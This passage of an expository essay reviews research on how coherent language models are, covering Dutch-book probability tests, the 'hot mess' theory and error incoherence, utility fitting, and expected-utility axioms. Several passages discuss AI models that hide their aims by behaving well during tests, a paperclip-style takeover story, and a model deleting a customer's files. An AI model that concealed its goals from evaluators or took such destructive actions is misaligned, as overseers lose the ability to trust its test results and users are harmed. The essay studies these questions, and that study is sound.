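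Tsvilodub and colleagues also asked whether the second copy merely acts like a Bayesian. They could read fairly accurate beliefs about the user's preferences from its internal activity, and changing those beliefs partly changed its recommendations. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) similarly tests whether the probabilities a model states can explain its decisions. Suppose a model gives two patients the same 30% chance of heart disease but, all else being equal, recommends treating only one. Its stated probabilities may be coherent, but something else explains why its recommendations differ.

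Another test doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. If a model predicts a series of similar events as a Bayesian would, its present prediction should equal the average of the predictions it would make after seeing the next event, weighted by the probability it gives each outcome. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. If it would move to 0.8 after a "yes" and 0.4 after a "no", the weighted average is 0.64, so its prediction tends to drift upwards even when its only new input is its own guesses. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that the language models of the time failed this test.

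### One forecaster or many?

In Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, putting all the questions in one query removed most of the incoherence. Filbry and colleagues found a similar effect in forecasts about politics, films and technology. When they asked related questions in separate chats, they could make a Dutch book in more than half the cases for nearly every model and type of test. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4, a smaller Google model. They conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no shared record to keep separate chats consistent.

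Perhaps, then, the separate chats are like different people, none of whom is incoherent. If one person has credence 0.6 in rain and another has 0.4, a bookmaker can buy a $1 ticket on rain from the second for 40 cents, sell one to the first for 60 cents and keep 20 cents. The two people disagree, but neither has made a mistake.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) list several candidates for what counts as one individual with a language model, including the model itself, a particular machine running it, and the model as it runs in one conversation. They think the third is a strong candidate, as are two others that depend partly on personas, the characters a model adopts. David Chalmers and others reject the model itself as a candidate, partly because its behaviour varies so much between contexts that no single set of beliefs fits it.

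This is a sensible argument about minds, but it makes coherence harder to test. If we draw the boundary of an individual wherever the answers stop agreeing, every individual we find will be fairly coherent. Researchers therefore have to decide which answers belong together before they look at them. Andrews suggests giving the model one role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, since it isn't clear that different roles should agree. But he thinks conflicting answers to two wordings of the same question do count as incoherence.

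For many purposes, it is enough to know who loses money when a model's answers are inconsistent. If an insurer lets a model set its prices, a customer can ask for a quote in two sessions and take the cheaper one. The insurer bears the loss whether the sessions involved one mind, two or none. A bank with a hundred clerks who quote different exchange rates has the same problem, even if each clerk is perfectly rational. So the score for separate sessions can matter a great deal to the insurer without showing that anyone has reasoned badly.

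In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Simon Goldstein distinguishes "the agent of the model" from "the agent of the context" and argues that anything that works by predicting the next word must be incoherent across separate prompts. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and the model's probability for "yes" is 0.4 when asked about A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for "A or B". These numbers are coherent, but if the model always outputs the likelier word, it will answer "no", "no" and "yes", which can't all be right. Goldstein argues that the same thing happens when the outputs are probabilities or choices, because what a text is most likely to say about an event is different from how likely the event is.

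If he is right, no such model can score perfectly across separate prompts, but it can still come close. GPT-OSS-120B was 0.002 away from coherence on the 14 questions.

### Two authors and a perfect predictor

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a simple example of how good prediction can produce clashing answers. Suppose that half of a model's training text comes from an author who says that a certain painting is a forgery, and half from an author who says it is genuine. The first writes formally 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a formal passage comes from the first author is

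$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.6$$

A perfect predictor of this text will therefore give "forgery" a probability of 0.6 after a formal question and 0.4 after an informal one. More text from the same authors wouldn't change these probabilities, because they are already correct.

A bookmaker can buy a $1 ticket on forgery for 40 cents in the informal session and sell one for 60 cents in the formal session, making 20 cents whether or not the painting is forged. Dragonevskiy's theorem gives 20 cents as the guaranteed profit, but his definition limits the total stake to $1, and two $1 tickets exceed that limit. With two 50-cent tickets, the profit is 10 cents. This matches the distance from coherence, since each answer has to move by 0.1 to reach 0.5. His experiments use the halved figure, so only the theorem's figure is twice what it should be.

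One objection is that the predictor is right to take style into account, because style is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy agrees that this is true of the training text. But when a user asks a question, whether it is phrased formally or informally isn't evidence about the painting, so the company that offers the model should want the same answer to both versions. That is a good reason to change the model, but not to call the predictor irrational, since its 0.6 was a probability about how a text continues, and only the user reads it as a probability of forgery.

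Something similar happens in real models, though the cause may be different. Dragonevskiy put the same claims to small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series as yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English. The average profit from betting on one language against the other was 0.15 for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and 0.06 for the largest, which has 7 billion.

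### Training the profit away

Dragonevskiy then trained the smallest model to leave the bookmaker less profit. One version trained only on true and false statements. Another also received a penalty equal to the bookmaker's profit from betting on a statement against its negation and on one question format against another. On new questions, the bookmaker's typical profit from negation bets was 0.33 with the first version and 0.003 with the second.

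But two of the four training runs with the penalty went wrong, and the models did no better than chance on simple chains of reasoning. Dragonevskiy found two ways this could happen. A model could drift towards answering 0.5 to everything, which removes all profit from these bets, or it could give extreme answers that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth.

He therefore added a Brier score on statements whose truth was known, so that the model also had to be accurate. Eight of ten new runs stayed stable. The average profit between formats was 0.041, compared with 0.116 for the models trained on facts alone, and accuracy on new facts was about the same (85% against 83%). The penalty was responsible for the lower profit between formats, since adding the Brier score without it didn't reduce that profit. On negations, the Brier score alone cut the profit by more than half,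 and the penalty accounted for the rest of the reduction.

Extreme confidence can also make an untrained model look coherent. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a typical profit of only 0.0001 within a single question format, but nearly all its answers were close to 0 or 1, even about invented people and objects, where the answer should be near 0.5. A model that picks a side at random, gives it 0.999 and gives the negation 0.001 will pass the negation test every time. When such a model does contradict itself, the contradiction is large. On questions about which of two mountains is higher or which of two rivers is longer, the typical profit from bets on negations and reworded questions was between 0.43 and 0.48, where the maximum for such a pair of bets is 0.50.

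Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found the same problem in another Qwen model. They used two-part questions, such as where the author of a certain book was born. The model's confidence in the full answer should never be higher than its confidence in the second part once it has been told who the author is. Its stated confidence broke this rule only 4.9% of the time, mainly because it was nearly always close to 1. When they measured confidence by how often 16 attempts produced the same answer, it broke the rule 31% of the time. Some of those violations may be due to chance, since 16 attempts can't reliably show which of two close frequencies is higher. The stated confidences in different answers to a single question, only one of which could be right, should also have added up to 1, but their total was off by about 5 on average.

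Dragonevskiy proposes to define a model's degree of understanding by how little a bookmaker can profit by betting against it. By this definition, the 7-billion-parameter model understands "is the capital of" but not "is higher than". This helps find weak spots, but "understanding" is the wrong word for it. If the bookmaker may bet only on negations and rewordings, the program that always answers 0.5 would count as understanding every word in every language. It would fail with more kinds of bet, but someone with a fully consistent theory that the earth is flat would still pass. Dragonevskiy accepts that coherence doesn't prevent factual errors and is necessary but not sufficient for knowledge.

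The score is no better as evidence of intelligence, since the program that always answers 0.5 takes one line of code. For GPT-OSS-120B, the evidence supports the narrower claim that a bookmaker could win an average of a fifth of a cent per dollar staked on its answers to 14 questions about the next day's return, given in separate sessions with one standard wording.

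## Whether more capable language models are more coherent

In a well-known story about AI risk, the owner of a paperclip company tells a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and it overthrows the world's governments because they are in the way. To do this, the machine has to be extremely capable and stick to one goal through everything it does. Many people expect these two qualities to go together, so that a system gets closer to an ideal agent as it gets more intelligent. Researchers disputed this well before they could test it on language models.

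### Momentum and fitness

According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, AI researcher Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, whether for a planet or a tennis ball. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but no simple equation gives a beetle's fitness, because it depends on nearly everything about the beetle and its surroundings. If intelligence resembles momentum, the theory of ideal agents may describe what all minds approach as they improve, but if it resembles fitness, a much smarter mind could be no more coherent than ours.

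Ngo doubted the momentum view. A friend had told him that accepting a contradiction in one's moral preferences was like accepting that 51 is prime, and that the contradiction would make a mind with a vastly larger brain break down. Ngo thought moral preferences were more like tastes in food. He also thought a much smarter agent could still be made of loosely connected parts, and that there might be no single correct way to scale a person up.

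Some critics replied that biologists have a mathematical theory of fitness, even though each animal is complicated. Another argued that the astronomers who expected planets to move in circles were wrong, but their successors found the right curves, while anyone who expected only exceptions had nothing to work with. Ngo answered that people who study happiness, or why some companies succeed, get further with experiments than with elegant equations. Others said that their research on ideal agents didn't depend on realism, and according to the wiki page, people disagree even about what the disagreement is. Ngo now holds a view close to the one he criticized.

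A simple theory of ideal agents could exist even if no one ever builds a machine that resembles such an agent, so we can't infer from the analogies what happens as language models improve.

### Asking scientists to rank crows and companies

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, which he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. He observed that people, the cleverest animals on earth, constantly change their goals and undermine their own plans.

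To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 machine-learning models, living things, well-known people and institutions. Five rankers sorted the list by intelligence, and a different six sorted it by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis. He explained coherence in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the thing is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

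In a survey that Sohl-Dickstein called a pilot, people ranked living things, institutions and machine-learning models for intelligence and coherence. Within each group, those that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence. But the rankers agreed far less about coherence than about intelligence, so they may have understood coherence differently. Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones and only seem less so because we understand less of what they do.

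Readers developed this objection. An oak tree does so little that it is easy to describe as pursuing growth, but if it could get water only by pulling a lever, it would dry out without pulling it. The rankers may have been judging how simple a thing's behaviour is to describe rather than how well it pursues a goal. The choice of institutions could also have produced part of the result. People tend to think of successful institutions, which may have succeeded by being clever or single-minded, while those that are neither stay obscure. On such a list, the cleverer institutions will seem less single-minded even if the two qualities are unrelated.

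The survey is also weak evidence about danger. A reply to the essay's forum copy, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, points out that the argument seems to assume an agent can harm a weaker one only by being more coherent. If stronger agents are less coherent, they could then never harm weaker ones. But people have wiped out many simpler animals, which are more coherent than people by the rankers' standard. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* recommends asking instead how much influence a system has on its surroundings.

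Sohl-Dickstein had allowed for this by suggesting that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 9. An agent with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% coherently has an effectiveness of 30, so it is more effective despite being less coherent.

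### Splitting a model's errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, January 2026) used measurements instead of the rankers' impressions. Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, was a co-author. The team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. These were leading models when the team did the research in summer 2025, but much stronger ones have since replaced them. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed real software bugs, and answered questions about AI safety, such as whether they would accept changes to their goals. Each model usually made at least 30 attempts at every task.

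The researchers wanted to know whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time. Suppose that on each attempt it states a probability for the right answer. Its squared bias is the squared gap between 1 and its average probability. Its variance is the average squared gap between its individual probabilities and that average. The two add up to its average squared error, which is a Brier score, and error incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

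$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} \qquad\quad \text{error incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Hägele and colleagues add up the variance across a set of questions and divide it by the total error. Their main results for multiple-choice questions use a logarithmic measure of error, but the Brier version gave similar results.

Error incoherence does not measure vulnerability to Dutch books. The program that answers 0.5 to every question has an error incoherence of zero because its answers never vary, but a bookmaker could still win 25 cents per dollar from it on the questions about share returns.

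The clearest finding is that, in every setting, error incoherence was highest on the questions where a model reasoned longest or took the most actions. This doesn't follow merely from harder questions taking longer and producing more mistakes, although some readers found it obvious for that reason. A model that misunderstands a hard question can make the same mistake every time, which would count as bias. Among attempts at the same question, those longer than the median also had much higher error incoherence than shorter ones, though they were about equally accurate.

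That doesn't show that long reasoning causes the variation, because a model may reason for longer on attempts where it has already become confused. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

The results for size are less clear. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones had lower error incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the rise was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small models of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger models had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster, meaning that as size increased, the models improved faster at learning where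 the lowest point was than at reaching it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues call the overall relationship between intelligence and error incoherence "inconsistent". They still take the results as some evidence that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the paperclip story. In their example, an AI is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

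### A better model with a higher score

Imagine an older and a newer model answering the same question many times:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability it gives the right answer | 0.6 on half its attempts, 0.8 on the rest | 1 on nine attempts in ten, 0.9 on the tenth |
| Squared bias | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Total error | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Error incoherence | 0.1 | 0.9 |

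The newer model's total error is a hundredth of the older model's, and its answers also vary less. Its error incoherence is nine times higher only because its bias fell proportionally more than its variance.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* uses a similar example to question whether a high score is reassuring. A machine that makes almost no errors could be extremely good at achieving its goals, whatever the make-up of its few errors. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

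One of the paper's authors accepted the point about the broken model but thought the newer model would be less worrying. The measure describes what failures look like, not how often they happen. If a powerful system fails mostly through variance, then any goal it pursues that nobody trained it to have is unlikely to last long or recur in other conversations. The author made an exception for systems that people have trained towards a bad goal. For that reason, Hägele and colleagues want more research on badly specified goals, which would show up as bias.

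The critics also complained that the study leaves out systems that hide their aims. The author replied that such a system would consistently bring about an outcome we don't want, and so would have a high bias. This is true once the system acts on its aims. But if it behaves well throughout the tests, researchers will see only its ordinary mistakes, which may well be random. Finding mostly random errors in a test is therefore poor evidence that a system has no hidden goal.

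Hägele and colleagues also argued that very few of the ways a complicated system could behave involve steadily pursuing a fixed goal, so we shouldn't expect training to produce this without a lot of effort. Critics answered that very few involve writing grammatical English either, yet training routinely produces that. AI companies also work hard on getting models to finish long tasks, which requires keeping to a goal. The author agreed that companies are reducing the total error but saw no sign that they are trying to change how it divides between bias and variance. That division therefore has to be determined by experiment, and these experiments used models far weaker than the ones people are worried about.

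The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* made matters worse by calling the quantity "incoherence", which readers naturally took to mean muddled reasoning or a lack of goals. The researchers later changed the term to "error-incoherence" and toned down parts of their blog post.

### Preferences that fit a ranking

Other researchers have found that models become more consistent as they improve. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, which included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to choose one outcome from each pair by answering "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question, swapped the order of the options and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

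They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ². To predict how a model chooses between outcomes *x* and *y*, they calculate

$$z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

The probability that the model chooses *x* is then the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time.

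Utilities of this kind predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles like the one with tea, coffee and juice. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, while choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in 25%. Larger models' utilities for gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, also came closer to the probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities, as expected utility theory requires.

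This goes well beyond the budget tests on GPT-3.5, which covered only two goods at a time. But if a model always picks whichever option comes first, the method's swapping of the order makes it look indifferent between the two rather than inconsistent. The choices also predicted the models' other answers only moderately well. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time.

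One result suggests that larger models are further from the ideal in how they value future money. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum later. As models got larger, their choices fitted a hyperbolic curve better and an exponential curve worse. On a hyperbolic curve, the value of a payment *n* months away is divided by something like 1 + 0.1*n*. Someone who discounts this way prefers $100 now (worth 100) to $120 in three months (worth 92). A year ahead of time, though, she prefers the $120 (worth 48 against 45). She therefore plans to wait, but changes her mind when the day comes. Exponential discounting would prevent this reversal. The earlier payment in the study was always immediate, so the researchers didn't test whether the models would really switch.

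### Four axioms and a fearful model

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the conditions behind expected utility theory one at a time, mostly on small models that anyone can download:

- **Completeness.** The model chooses between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, then sees the options in the other order. It fails if its choice changes or it can't decide.
- **Transitivity.** The model compares three options in pairs, and its choices must not form a cycle.
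- **Continuity.** The model chooses between $20 for certain and a gamble on $30 or $10. As the chance of $30 rises from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points, it should switch to the gamble once and not switch back.
- **Independence.** If the model prefers $30 to $20, it should also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20 when the remaining 33% brings $10 in both cases.

Models that reasoned in writing before answering complied more often than models that didn't. Part of the difference comes from skill at arithmetic. In the tests of continuity and independence, the prompt told the model to maximize its money, so a model could pass by calculating correctly, whatever its own preferences were. In other tasks without that instruction, the reasoning models still tended to pick the option with the highest average payoff.

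The reasoning models still answered some questions strangely. They named lower prices for selling an object than for buying it, the reverse of what people usually do, so a trader could profit from them as he did from the fruit shopper. Qwen3-4B, the model that Tak and colleagues studied most closely, required less compensation for longer delays. A larger version, Qwen3-8B, correctly required more.

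Tak and colleagues then told Qwen3-4B to pretend to be afraid. Its compliance with the axioms fell only slightly, but it almost stopped gambling, even when the gamble was worth more on average than the sure payment. When they told it to pretend to be angry, it accepted gambles worth less on average than the sure payment.

### How both trends can hold

Hägele and colleagues measure variation between attempts, while the other two studies remove most of it. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over repeated answers, and Tak and colleagues always took the model's most likely next word, so that repeating a question would give the same answer.

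A single model family can therefore show both trends. Suppose three medical treatments are good, fair and poor, and we ask two models to pick the better of each pair. This is how often they are right:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Good against fair | 80% | 95% |
| Fair against poor | 80% | 95% |
| Good against poor | 20% | 95% |

The small model's usual answers form a cycle because it generally prefers the poor treatment to the good one. The large model's usual answers give the correct ranking, and it errs only occasionally. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, a model that is right on a pair with frequency *p* has an error of 1 − *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) on that pair. Over the three pairs, the small model has a total error of 1.2 and a variance of 0.48, so its error incoherence is 0.4. The large model has a total error of 0.15 and a variance of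 about 0.14, so its error incoherence is 0.95.

The results on reasoning don't conflict either, because Tak and colleagues compared models that reasoned with models that didn't, while Hägele and colleagues looked only at models that reasoned. Hägele and colleagues found that errors were more incoherent on the models' longest attempts, but usually slightly less incoherent when they allowed a model more reasoning overall.

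### Intelligence, goals and repeated attempts

None of these scores measures intelligence. A program that always prefers whichever outcome comes first in the alphabet has complete preferences with no cycles, and a utility function fits them perfectly. A program that always answers "B" has an error incoherence of zero. Mazeika and colleagues found fewer cycles in models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge, so among similar models the absence of cycles is some evidence of ability, though the knowledge test measures ability more directly.

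A good score on preferences also doesn't show what the preferences are. Mazeika and colleagues examined the utilities they had calculated from the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and found that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A model that valued all lives equally could have been just as consistent. A model's ranking can also be consistent under one prompt but change under another, as the frightened and angry versions of Qwen3-4B showed.

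A system with high error incoherence can still have a goal. An archer with an unsteady hand misses in a different direction each time, but spectators can tell which target she is aiming at. To infer a goal from behaviour, we have to look at what all the attempts, including the successful ones, have in common. Error incoherence measures only how much of the error comes from variance rather than bias.

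It is more useful for deciding whether to run a model several times. Averaging independent attempts divides the variance by their number but doesn't change the bias, and Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini. With nine attempts, the newer model in the earlier table would cut its error from 0.001 to 0.0002. The older model's error would fall only from 0.10 to 0.091, because most of it comes from repeating the same mistake. Averaging works for exam questions, but it can't restore a customer's files after a model has deleted them, even if the model would have left them alone on the other eight attempts.
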